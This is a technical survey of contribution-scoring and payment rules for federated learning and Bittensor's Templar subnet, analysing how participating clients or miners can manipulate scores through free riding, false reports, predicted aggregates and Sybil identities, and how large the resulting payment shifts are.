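Suppose $K = 10{,}000$ and $c = 1$. A client on its own would use 100 examples and have a loss of 200. If three such clients each use 100 examples together, each has a loss of 133.3. But a client that stops contributing lowers its loss to 50, because the others' 200 examples still give it a decent model, and if all three stop for this reason, nobody trains.

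The first remedy is a penalty for using any amount other than $m^*$. Each client reports its cost, the server works out $m^*$ from it, and the client pays

$$P(m) = \lambda\left(m^* - m + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\left[c - \frac{K}{(m^*+M)^2}\right]\right)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the harshness. The term in square brackets is what a client at $m^*$ would save by using one example fewer. It makes the penalty rise at exactly that rate, which cancels the saving. At a middling setting of $\lambda$ in the example, the penalty is 33.3 for a client that uses 100 examples and 181.5 for one that uses none. Their total losses are then 166.7 and 231.5, so contributing is the better choice.

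A client can get around this by exaggerating its cost. If it reports a cost of 4 instead of 1, the server expects only 50 examples from it. FACT (federated agent cost truthfulness) therefore adds an entry fee and a lottery. The fee equals everything the client gains by joining, after the penalty. Fee and penalty together always come to

$$\frac{K}{m} - \frac{K}{m+M}$$

which leaves the client with the same loss as if it had trained alone. Its best choice is again 100 examples.

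After training, the server holds the lottery by randomly dividing the clients into groups of three. In each group, the client with the middle reported cost wins a prize taken from the other clients' fees. A client's chance of winning is $2F(1-F)$, where $F$ is the fraction of clients whose costs are below the cost it reports. This chance is highest, at one half, when the client reports the median. Bornstein and colleagues assume that clients know nothing about each other's costs, so each believes that its own cost is the median. Reporting a higher or lower cost would then reduce its chance of winning.

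This is a strong assumption, since a small hospital may well know that its data are unusually expensive. If 90% of the clients have lower costs, it wins 18% of the time by reporting its true cost and 50% of the time by reporting the median. The clients' beliefs also can't all be right, because each expects to win half the time but only one in three wins.

The experiments make the same assumption. Bornstein and colleagues drew the competing costs from a bell curve centred on each client's true cost, so a truthful report was bound to do best. With 16 clients, FACT reduced the average loss by a factor of up to three on CIFAR-10 and up to four on handwritten digits, compared with training alone. In a test with ten simulated hospitals classifying skin lesions, the loss fell by almost 66%. The theory covers only IID data, though some experiments used non-IID data.

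A more serious gap is that no step in FACT checks $m$, the amount of data a client used. A false cost only changes a client's chance in the lottery, because the fee and the penalty cancel, but the server prevents free riding by charging more to clients that use less data. In the example, a client that claims 100 examples and uses none pays 66.7 in fee and penalty and has a model error of 50. Its loss before any prize is 116.7, compared with 200 for an honest client. Bornstein and colleagues exclude malicious updates, collusion and a dishonest server, but their assumption that clients are selfish and all want a low loss covers a client that sends delta weights and overstates its data.

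### Scores from everybody else

Secure aggregation gives clients a different opportunity to lie. The server sees only the global model before and after the round. Only client $k$ knows its own update, so only $k$ can compute the model that the others would have produced without it, by subtracting its share $\Delta_k/n$ from the new global model (where $n$ is the number of clients, all with equal weight). It can also add that share to the old model to see what it would have achieved alone. The server can send out a test set and ask for the results, but it cannot verify them, so the client can report any leave-one-out score it wants.

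Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, propose two scores for this situation. Fair-Private uses everything a client can measure about itself:

$$\alpha_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(N) - v(N\setminus\{k\})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{k\}) - v(\varnothing)\big], \qquad \mathrm{FP}(k) = \frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j \alpha_j}\,v(N)$$

The first bracket is the leave-one-out score, which is what $k$ adds by joining last. The second is what $k$ adds by joining first. The Shapley value would also count what $k$ adds at the positions in between, which nobody can measure here. The division makes the scores add up to the quality of the full model.

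Fair-Private still relies on clients to report on themselves. Everybody-Else asks each client how much the others are worth without it. Client $k$ reports

$$r_k = \big[v(N) - v(\{k\})\big] + \big[v(N\setminus\{k\}) - v(\varnothing)\big]$$

and the server scores each client from the reports of all the others:

$$\mathrm{EE}(k) = \frac{\sum_{j\neq k} r_j}{(n-1)\sum_j r_j}\,v(N)$$

The other clients all assess $k$ in their reports, but each of them is missing from one of those reports.

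Jaramillo Velez and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this score with a three-client game. Client A adds nothing to any coalition, B always adds 1 and C always adds 2, so the full model has a quality of 3.

| Client | Shapley value | Fair-Private | Own report | Sum of the others' reports | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1.25 |

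The ranking is right, but A receives a quarter of the total although it contributes nothing, and C receives less than twice as much as A. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues consider this a minor drawback, because a real free rider would disguise itself with noise instead of sending an update of zero.

The price grows with the number of clients. When the clients' values simply add up, as they do in this game, a client worth $x$ out of a total of $V$ receives

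$$\frac{(n-2)\,V + x}{(n-1)^2}$$

With ten clients, Everybody-Else splits the total almost equally. A client that adds nothing gets 9.9% of the total, and one that supplies all of it gets 11.1%.

The published comparisons don't show this. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested both scores on three collections of medical images and on CIFAR-10, with nine clients and non-IID data. They mainly measured how closely each score's ranking of the clients matched the ranking by per-round Shapley value, using a correlation that equals 1 when the order is the same. The correlation was 0.89 to 0.95 for Everybody-Else and 0.89 to 0.94 for Fair-Private, compared with 0.55 to 0.82 for leave-one-out and 0.00 to 0.21 for cosine similarity. Against Shapley values from retrained models, the correlation for Everybody-Else was 0.84 to 0.97. With 15 clients, its correlation with the per-round values fell to between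 0.84 and 0.87. The team also compared the sizes of the scores, but only after subtracting the lowest score from each and dividing by the mean of the results. In the three-client game, this turns both the scores 0, 1, 2 and the scores 0.75, 1, 1.25 into 0, 1, 2.

### A lie in the other direction

The two new scores perform so similarly because they contain the same information. A little algebra gives

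$$r_k = 2\big[v(N) - v(\varnothing) - \alpha_k\big]$$

so a client that reports $r_k$ also reveals $\alpha_k$, and with honest reports both rules produce the same order. They differ in which lie pays. Under Fair-Private, a client gains by overstating its own value. Under Everybody-Else, it gains by understating the value of the others.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues prove that no client can manipulate its own score directly, since the sum of the others' reports excludes its own. They acknowledge that a client could lower its rivals' scores by deflating its report. But the scores have a fixed total, so lowering some raises others. If A, which contributes nothing, reports 0 instead of 6, its score doubles to 1.5 and it moves into first place, ahead of C at 1 and B at 0.5.

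If the server rejects negative reports, a client can obtain at most $1/(n-1)$ of the total, which is half with three clients and 11.1% with ten. A client can also harm some rivals more than others. In a test on brain scans with six clients, one client's report accounted for between 13% and 31% of another client's score. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggested looking for abnormal reports or replacing the sum with a median, but did not test either. With three clients, a median would make no difference, because each score is based on two reports and the median of two reports is their average.

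Both scores also assume that clients train honestly and become selfish only afterwards. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues argue that honest training is the best known way for clients to get a good global model. ACE is a counterexample because its attacker scores higher by not training and usually still gets a good model. Secure aggregation doesn't hinder the attacker, which needs only past global models.

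In the earlier example, client A sends (1, 0), B sends (0, 1), and the free rider D sends their average, (0.5, 0.5), which is also the best model. Each client's share is a third of its update. Alone, D's share reduces the loss by 0.278, while A's or B's reduces it by 0.222. The reduction is 0.444 if only D is left out, and 0.389 if only A or only B is. Fair-Private and Everybody-Else both give all three clients 0.167. D gets a third of the credit even though it has no data and reports truthfully, because its poisoned update is already part of every model that the clients measure.

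The experiments included one kind of bad training, in which one client in nine flipped its labels. Both new scores ranked that client last more often than leave-one-out or cosine similarity did. The client was damaging the model without trying to earn a higher score.

### Paying for agreement with peers

Peer prediction comes from crowdsourcing, where a company asks many people questions to which it doesn't know the answers. The company pays people whose answers agree with their peers' more often than chance would explain. *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2026) describes how to apply this method to federated learning. In *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025), a client earns more the closer its model's loss is to the loss of a randomly chosen peer's model.

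*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, from May 2026, applies peer prediction to the updates themselves. It treats every parameter as a question with two possible answers, up or down. The payment for client $i$ works as follows:

1. The server reduces each client's update to its signs, +1 where a parameter went up and -1 where it went down.
2. It picks some peers for client $i$ at random, a set of bonus parameters, and two separate sets of penalty parameters.
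3. For each bonus parameter, client $i$ earns 1 if its sign matches the peer's.
4. The server then compares client $i$'s sign at a parameter from the first penalty set with the peer's sign at a parameter from the second, and deducts 1 if they match.
5. It averages the results over all bonus parameters and peers.

The deduction removes credit for chance agreement. A client that reports +1 everywhere matches a peer as often on unrelated parameters as on shared ones, so it earns nothing on average.

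Suppose the right direction for each parameter is up as often as down, and an honest client finds it 80% of the time. Two honest clients then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 68% of the time. By chance, they would agree 50% of the time.

| What the client reports | Agreement with an honest peer | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Its honest signs | 68% | 0.18 |
| Random signs, or always +1 | 50% | 0 |
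| Honest signs for 75% of parameters, random ones for the rest | 63.5% | 0.135 |
| All its signs reversed | 32% | -0.18 |

A second version, for servers with a public dataset, has clients report predicted labels instead of signs. Neither version needs the true answers or an estimate of how clients' reports are distributed. An earlier rule, Correlated Agreement, needed such an estimate and gave full reward to a client that reversed all its answers, because reversed answers are still perfectly correlated with honest ones.

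### What the theorem requires

Let $a$ and $b$ be the answers that two clients find by honest work, and let $D(a,b)$ be the probability of that pair minus what it would be if the answers were unrelated. If the clients use the functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ to turn what they found into what they report, the expected payment is

$$E(f_1, f_2) = \sum_{a,b} D(a,b)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_1(a) = f_2(b)\}$$

where the last factor is 1 if the reports match and 0 otherwise. The main assumption is that $D$ is positive when $a = b$ and negative when they differ. Truthful reports then collect every positive term and no negative one, so no other pair of functions can earn more. Only a relabelling shared by both clients, such as both reversing every sign, earns as much.

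With two possible answers, $D$ has this pattern if each client is right more than half the time and the clients' errors are independent. A second result deals with dishonest peers. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the clients reverse their signs and honest clients are wrong with probability $q$, an honest client expects

$$(1-2\lambda)\left[\tfrac{1}{2} - 2q(1-q)\right]$$

This is positive as long as fewer than half the clients are dishonest. In the example, having 30% dishonest clients reduces an honest client's payment from 0.18 to 0.072. The proof also assumes that clients cannot tell bonus parameters from penalty parameters.

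Non-IID data reduce the payments. When five clients held very uneven mixes of handwritten digits, honest clients earned only 0.039. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement* puts the payment at zero if a client and its peer each hold a single, different class, because they have no shared knowledge to check each other with. That is reasonable for a test of truthfulness, but a client with rare and useful data then earns little, as it does under cosine similarity.

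### Tests on language models

In the main tests, clients fine-tuned language models of seven to eight billion parameters for general knowledge, finance, medicine and programming. They trained only adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a fixed model. Each test had 10 or 20 clients with equal shares of IID data, and two of these clients took part in each of the ten rounds. The tests compared an honest client's payments with those for several kinds of manipulated update. The client's peer was honest in every case.

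Honest clients earned about 0.21 to 0.45, depending on the subject. Clients that sent all-zero or random updates earned about nothing, and those that sent reversed updates earned -0.37 to -0.46. A client that sent honest values for 75% of its parameters and random ones for the rest earned about half the honest payment. With 50% honest values, it earned about a quarter of the honest payment, and with 25%, almost nothing.

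In these last results, the manipulation reduced payments by more than the rule implies. A client that randomises the signs of a quarter of its parameters should lose a quarter of its payment when paired with an honest peer, as in the table above. The reported payments are closer to the squares of the honest fractions (56%, 25% and 6%), which is what the rule would give if both clients in a pair had randomised their updates independently. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

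In the remaining tests, clients submitted old updates. A client that resubmitted its own update from two to five rounds earlier earned less the older the update was, and one that kept resubmitting its first update earned even less. But the more recent updates still earned a substantial payment, which suggests that information from past rounds helps a client agree with its peers.

The obvious attacks on a rule that rewards agreement are to submit a copy of a peer's current update, a copy of the last aggregate (delta weights) or a prediction of the next one (ACE). None of the tests included these attacks, and the theorem doesn't cover them because it applies only to reports that a client derives from its own honest work. Past global models give the client a second source of information, which may be better than its own data.

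In the example, a client that knew the right direction at every parameter would agree with an honest peer 80% of the time and earn 0.30, two thirds more than by honest training. A less accurate prediction also earns more whenever it is right more often than the client's own training, provided its errors are independent of the peer's. If a client's poor data give the right direction only 60% of the time, honest training earns it 0.06, while a prediction that is right 70% of the time earns 0.12. The clients with the worst data therefore have the most to gain from predicting. It is not yet known whether predicted signs are accurate enough in practice, especially for adapters, where the aggregate in these tests combined only two updates.

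*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement* sketches a protection against copying a peer's current update, as part of a plan to run the payments on a blockchain. Each client first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its report and reveals the report later, so no client can change its report after seeing the others'. This doesn't stop a client from predicting its report from past models, because it can do that without seeing the current reports. The payment rule also ignores the size of the changes in an update, so a client could multiply its update by 100 without losing any payment.

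### Scoring the variety in an update

To avoid penalising clients with unusual data, Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, score how many different things an update teaches the model. They use only the network's last layer, which has a row of parameters for each class. If $U$ is the matrix of changes to that layer, they compute the eigenvalues of $UU^\top$, scale them to sum to 1, and take the entropy:

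$$S = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The eigenvalues $p_j$ show how the update's strength is spread over independent directions. Late in training, these directions roughly correspond to classes. With ten classes, an update that changes only one direction has an entropy of 0, and one that changes all ten equally has the maximum of 2.30.

SpectralFed uses this entropy, smoothed over the rounds, as the client's aggregation weight. SpectralFuse combines it with the cosine similarity between the client's update and the aggregate, calculated class by class, and gives more influence to whichever of the two measures ranks the clients more steadily. Ukaye and colleagues compared the weights with the accuracy each client reached by training alone. On CIFAR-100 with five kinds of non-IID split, the correlation ranged from 0.74 to 0.95 for SpectralFuse and from -0.07 to 0.56 for GDR. On skin lesions, GDR's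 correlation was slightly higher, at 0.88 compared with 0.86 for SpectralFuse.

Ukaye and colleagues tested only one, mild form of dishonesty. One client in five duplicated a very small amount of data until its dataset looked as large as the average, then trained normally. Both methods usually identified it from the middle of training onwards, with some false alarms in the early rounds. They leave it to other research to study clients that craft their updates.

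Such clients would probably score well. Long rows of a random matrix are nearly at right angles to each other, so noise spreads its strength almost evenly across directions and should get close to the maximum entropy. SpectralFed might therefore give a free rider that sends noise one of the largest weights. The cosine similarity in SpectralFuse would penalize noise but not an ACE update, which resembles the aggregate and covers all the classes that the honest clients hold.

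### Which attacks each rule covers

The papers that introduced these rules report no tests against ACE, Self Improvement or Targeted Decrease. For each rule, the table lists the dishonest behaviour that a proof or experiment addresses, and other ways of cheating that remain open.

| Rule | Proved or tested against | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| FACT | False costs, if each client believes its cost is the median | False claims about the amount of data used, crafted updates |
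| Truth-Shapley | Better or worse data during coalition retraining | Poisoned main training, returning the finished global model, splitting into several clients |
| Fair-Private | Flipped labels, with honest reports | False reports about oneself, crafted updates |
| Everybody-Else | Flipped labels; false reports only as far as a client's own report stays out of the sum for its score | Deflated reports, which also raise the liar's share; crafted updates |
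| Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement | Zero, random, partly random and reversed updates, a client's own old updates | Copied or predicted aggregates, enlarged updates |
| SpectralFed and SpectralFuse | A small dataset duplicated to look larger | Random noise, copied or predicted aggregates |

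## What manipulated scores do to payments

Suppose the server in the ACE experiments had divided a payment of 1,000,000 among its ten clients in proportion to their scores. The score shares that Xu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 would then also be shares of the payment.

| Scoring rule and data | Attacker, honest | Attacker with ACE | Change for the other nine together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFFL, unequal sizes | 45,000 | 196,000 | -15.8% |
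| RFFL, equal data | 96,000 | 192,000 | -10.6% |
| CFFL, unequal sizes | 86,000 | 106,000 | -2.2% |
| CFFL, equal data | 99,000 | 105,000 | -0.7% |

In the first row, the attacker's payment more than quadruples, and the average honest client gets 89,000 instead of 106,000. In the last row, the attacker gains only 6,000.

### How widely a rule spreads its scores

The attack is the same in all four rows, apart from an extra prediction step under CFFL. The payments differ mainly because RFFL leaves more room above the honest clients. If the nine honest clients have an average score of $h$ and the highest possible score is 1, the attacker's share cannot exceed

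$$\frac{1}{1 + 9h}$$

Under CFFL, if honest models are right 70% of the time, even a perfect model would earn only 137,000. Under RFFL, honest updates had an average similarity to the aggregate of at most about 0.47. At that level, an update could earn at most 191,000, and a good prediction earns almost that much. If honest similarity fell to 0.2, the maximum would rise to 357,000.

A server could therefore reduce the profit from cheating by choosing a rule that gives clients similar scores, but such a rule also does little to reward good data. The smallest client in the unequal split held 1.8% of the training images, but with honest training it would have received 8.6% of the money under CFFL and 4.5% under RFFL. At the extreme, paying everyone equally leaves nothing to manipulate but gives a large bank no reason to join.

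The payment formula can also widen the spread. If the server squared the scores before dividing the money, and the nine honest clients had equal scores, the attacker in the second row would get 337,000 instead of 192,000, and the attacker in the last row would get 110,000. Both attackers ranked first, so each would get the full 1,000,000 if the server paid only the top client.

When scores are negative, the attacker's gain depends on how the server converts them into payments. With unequal classes, the attacker's honest leave-one-out share was -1.993, which a strictly proportional rule would turn into a bill for 1,993,000. ACE would reduce the bill to 60,000. A server would more plausibly pay nothing for a negative score, and this attacker would then gain nothing from ACE. Under FedSV with the same data, ACE raised the share from -0.392 to 0.119, so the attacker would go from no payment to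 as much as 119,000.

### Rewards paid in models and weights

Money paid to one client is not available to another, but a server can give the same model to any number of clients. An attacker who tricks the server into sending them a better model therefore need not harm the honest clients, but those clients do lose if the server sets each client's download relative to the highest score. In the RFFL run with equal data, the average honest client scored 47% as much as the attacker, so it would receive 47% of the combined update. Under CFFL, it would receive 95%.

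A client that receives only half of an update can lose less than half of the accuracy, especially if the server withholds the smallest changes first. The ACE experiments did not measure how much accuracy honest clients would lose, because the server sent every client the full model.

RFFL and GDR also use past scores as aggregation weights. An attacker whose weight rises with its score from 0.045 to 0.196 has more than four times as much influence on the global model. The extra weight is harmless as long as the attacker predicts the aggregate well. If the attacker predicts badly, or later decides to sabotage the model, its update counts more than those of most honest clients.

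### Would honest clients leave?

Researchers often argue that unfair payments drive away the clients with the best data. Xu and colleagues expect banks with good data to lose interest in taking part over the long term, and Pejo and colleagues warn that a collaboration without an effective reward scheme could collapse. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya state that participation falls significantly without incentives, but give no figures. None of the three works measured how many clients leave, or how much underpayment it takes to make them leave.

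The argument is plausible in simple cases. Suppose a bank would need 95,000 to cover its costs, after allowing for the value of the model. It would stay for a payment of 106,000 and leave for 89,000. If the bank's data helped the model earn its profit, its departure would shrink the total to be divided, and the attacker would lose some of what it had gained. But a bank that values the model highly might stay even without payment. An honest client may also not know that it is underpaid, since it sees only a lower score and cannot tell whether a rival cheated or had better data.

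### Tokens for similar updates

In *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning*, Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues (2026) did pay their simulated clients, in blockchain tokens that the clients could spend on services but not sell. Thirty clients trained a digit classifier with about 44,000 parameters on non-IID MNIST data for 20 rounds, and the server selected ten clients for each round. Five of the 30 were dishonest: two sent updates of zero, two sent random noise, and one resubmitted old updates. The researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

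The server scored each update from 0 to 100 by its cosine similarity to the average, counting negative similarities as zero. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, then divided the tokens in proportion to the scores.

Noise should score close to zero, since it is nearly at right angles to any fixed direction. But the average is not a fixed direction, since it includes the noise. If $K$ clients have equal weight and client $i$ sends $\Delta_i$, the average is

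$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\Delta_i + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \ne i}\Delta_j$$

To get the cosine similarity, take the dot product of $\Delta_i$ with this average and divide by both lengths. If $\Delta_i$ is noise, its dot products with the other updates are close to zero, and only its product with itself remains:

$$\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta) \approx \frac{\|\Delta_i\|^2 / K}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\bar\Delta\|} = \frac{\|\Delta_i\|}{K\,\|\bar\Delta\|}$$

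Sendros and colleagues call this self-inclusion bias. The noise stayed about 2.1 long throughout training, while the average shrank because honest clients had less to change as the model converged. The noise's similarity to the average therefore rose, even though the noise was no more useful.

| Round | Length of the noise | Length of the average | Predicted similarity | Measured similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
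| 2 | 2.10 | 1.73 | 0.121 | 0.117 |
| 5 | 2.12 | 0.68 | 0.310 | 0.303 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 0.43 | 0.491 | 0.496 |
| 18 | 2.11 | 0.31 | 0.682 | 0.681 |

In all 11 rounds that they checked, the formula was within 4% of the measured value.

Honest clients' scores fell at the same time, from an average of 72.1 in the first five rounds to 28.0 in the last five. The noise explains part of this drop. When the average is 0.33 long, one noise client contributes a component of length 0.21 at right angles to the rest, which lowers every honest client's similarity by about 23%. Two noise clients in the same round would lower it by 56%. Updates from clients with different data probably also differ more in direction late in training.

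By the same algebra, the noise clients could have raised their similarity to 0.5 as early as round 2 by submitting noise about 4.7 times as long. Amplifying an ACE prediction works for the same reason, but amplified noise would harm the model far more. Under RFFL or GDR, a client's aggregation weight replaces $1/K$ in the formula, so a high score in one round makes a high score in the next more likely.

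### What happened when the scores were hidden

Publishing scores on a blockchain reveals how useful each client's data are. In a second version, clients keep their scores secret and prove only that they scored at least 50. They use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. The contract then divides the tokens equally among the clients that pass if their stakes are equal, as they were in the experiment.

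| | Public scores | Hidden scores, threshold of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest clients' share of the tokens | 10.27% | 24.51% |
| Standard deviation of that share | 0.71 points | 6.93 points |
| Inequality among honest clients (Gini, 0 = equal) | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Rounds in which only dishonest clients were paid | 0 | 3.0 |
| Rounds in which nobody was paid | 0 | 1.33 |

The dishonest clients made up 16.7% of the group. They received less than an equal share of the tokens when scores were public, and their share was about 2.4 times as large when scores were hidden. For every 1,000,000 tokens paid out, the average honest client would get 35,900 with public scores and 30,200 with hidden scores. The difference varied widely across the three seeds, which is a small sample.

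In the run the researchers describe in detail, the threshold worked well for the first five rounds, when seven to nine honest clients passed in each round and no dishonest ones did. Fewer honest clients passed after that. In rounds 10 to 13, only one or two clients passed, and in round 14 none did, so the contract cancelled the payment. In rounds 17 to 20, only noise clients passed, and they received all the tokens.

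The damage in these results came from a biased score and a fixed pass mark. Sendros and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off between privacy and fairness, but a public threshold of 50 would have led to exactly the same payments. Public scores had the same bias, with milder effects. If nine honest clients each score 28 and one noise client scores 64, the noise client gets 20% of the round's tokens, twice an equal share.

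Another, simpler weakness of the hidden version is that its proof, as built, is not tied to the score the server calculated, so a client could make up a passing score and prove that instead. Sendros and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the server sign each score together with the round and the client's address. Their experiment used a stand-in for the proof checker.

### Sybil identities

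A pass mark also affects an attacker that registers several accounts. If $s$ such Sybil identities each score $Q_s$, and $n$ honest clients score $Q_h$ on average, the attacker's share under public scores is

$$\frac{s\,Q_s}{n\,Q_h + s\,Q_s}$$

With a hidden threshold that everyone passes, Sybil identities receive a share $s/(n+s)$ of the payments, where $n$ is the number of honest clients and $s$ is the number of Sybil identities. Sendros and colleagues give an example with 20 honest clients that score 75 and Sybil identities that score exactly 50.

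| Sybil identities | Share with public scores | Share with hidden scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 25.0% | 33.3% |

The paper reports 3.3% and 25.4% for public scores, but its formula gives the figures above. The attacker gains from the threshold whenever its identities score below the honest participants' average, because a score that barely passes earns as much as an excellent one. Registering more identities raises the attacker's share under both rules, and by far more than hiding the scores does.

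This result does not explain the takeover in the last rounds, because the formula for hidden scores assumes that honest clients pass, and by then they had failed.

### Removing the bias

Sendros and colleagues propose several remedies but tested none of them:

- Compare each client with the average of the others. Noise would then have a similarity close to zero, but the zero-knowledge proof would become more complicated.
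- Use Shapley values, which require much more computing.
- Lower or raise the threshold as training proceeds.
- Stop training before the average becomes too short.
- Score clients on their record over many rounds, so that noise clients carry their early low scores with them.
- Confiscate the stakes of clients caught cheating.

The first remedy deals directly with the cause, but it would not stop ACE, because an update that predicts the aggregate also resembles the average of the other clients' updates. A record over many rounds would not stop ACE either, since an ACE attacker can score well from early on.

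Another option is to scale all updates to the same length before averaging them, as the original RFFL does. If ten scaled updates do not oppose each other overall, their average is at least 0.32 times as long as a single update. The similarity between noise and this average would then be at most about 0.32, so noise would fail a threshold of 0.5. Honest clients might also fail it if their updates disagreed enough.

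### Networks that already pay for updates

Companies that train models together do not necessarily pay each other by score. Pejo and colleagues cite MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project in which competing pharmaceutical companies used federated learning, as a real case where fair scoring is essential. However, they describe no payment or other reward that depended on scores there, so the example does not show that anyone stood to gain from a manipulated score.

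Bittensor, a blockchain network, provides clearer evidence. It is made up of subnets, separate competitions in which participants called miners earn tokens for work that validators score. One subnet, Templar, has trained language models this way. Its miners train on public text that the system assigns to them, not on private data, so this is not federated learning in the usual sense. But they send updates, and their pay depends on how the validators score those updates.

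Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe the scoring system, Gauntlet, and its use in training a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join without approval. In each round, the validator tests a few updates on random text and measures how much each one lowers the loss:

$$L(w^t) - L(w^t + \beta\,\Delta_k^t)$$

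where $\beta$ is a small step size. These values vary too much between rounds to compare directly, so the validator ranks the tested miners and updates a long-term rating for each, much as a games league rates its players. It then multiplies the rating by a measure of whether the miner really trained on its assigned text. If $p_k$ is the result, the miner's share of the reward is

$$\frac{(p_k - p_{\min})^2}{\sum_j (p_j - p_{\min})^2}$$

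Subtracting the lowest score from each score and squaring the results turns small differences in score into large differences in payment. If payments were proportional to scores, three miners with scores of 10, 11 and 12 would get 30%, 33% and 36% of the total, but under this formula they get 0%, 20% and 80%. A miner that can raise its score even slightly therefore has a strong reason to do so.

Lidin and colleagues square the scores to discourage miners from splitting their computing power among several accounts. If ten weak accounts each score a tenth as much as one strong account, squaring makes them worth a tenth as much in total, ignoring the subtraction of the lowest score. Squaring does not deter a miner who can copy one good update to ten accounts, since each copy scores as well as the original.

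Miners can easily copy each other's updates because they upload them to storage that everyone can read. To detect copying, the validator compares how much an update lowers the loss on the miner's assigned text and on other text. Real training should lower the loss more on the assigned text, while a copied update should lower it about equally on both, so a copying miner's multiplier should stay near zero over many rounds.

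The same test should catch a plain ACE prediction, because such a prediction contains nothing specific to the miner's assigned text. But the multiplier records only which of the two improvements was larger, not by how much, so a miner might pass by training briefly on its own text and then adding a copied or predicted update. Lidin and colleagues did not test this. Their controlled simulations covered only a miner that processed extra data and one that fell behind the others.

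Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the subnet later trained a model with 72 billion parameters. At least 70 miners took part over the whole run. On average, 24.4 miners submitted updates in each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. It left out updates that seemed poor or dishonest, including suspected copies, and accepted no more than 20 per round. The report gives no separate count of suspected copies.

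An undated guide, Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, describes three kinds of misconduct on the subnet. Two were forms of free riding for pay. Some miners copied others' updates, and some worked hard until they had a good score, then switched off their machines and went on collecting rewards. The third was sabotage. On one Christmas Day, someone sent updates with enormous values that disrupted the whole subnet and kept its developers busy for 48 hours.

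According to the guide, the top miners earn up to 28 TAO, Bittensor's token, per day. That would be about $8,200 at the $294 price given in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), though the earnings and price figures may come from different times.

The subnet's operators have also changed how much they pay. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, they destroyed half of the miners' rewards during the 72-billion-parameter run. After the run, the subnet switched to a competition that paid only the top-ranked miner, who received about 5% of the rewards, or nothing if the operators detected gaming. With a single prize, rank matters more than the size of the lead, as in the CFFL example.

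Other parts of Bittensor have similar problems:

- Bittensor's documentation warns that validators can copy each other's published scores instead of testing anything, and still collect their own rewards.
- Schilbe, in *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism*, describes a subnet that paid for AI shopping agents. Within weeks, agents with stored answers dominated the ranking, some with scores above 90%. These miners were not sending training updates, but they exploited a known test much as a client with the server's validation set could.
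- *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) proposes Shapley-based scores for miners that each hold one part of a large model. Those scores would have to withstand miners who are paid according to them.

The Templar runs could help show whether underpaid participants leave. Lidin and colleagues recorded how many miners took part in each round of the larger run, and had to lengthen its training schedule because participation was lower than planned. They did not compare departures with payments. The subnet's developer, Covenant AI, left Bittensor in April 2026, but The Block reports that the cause was a dispute over the network's governance.
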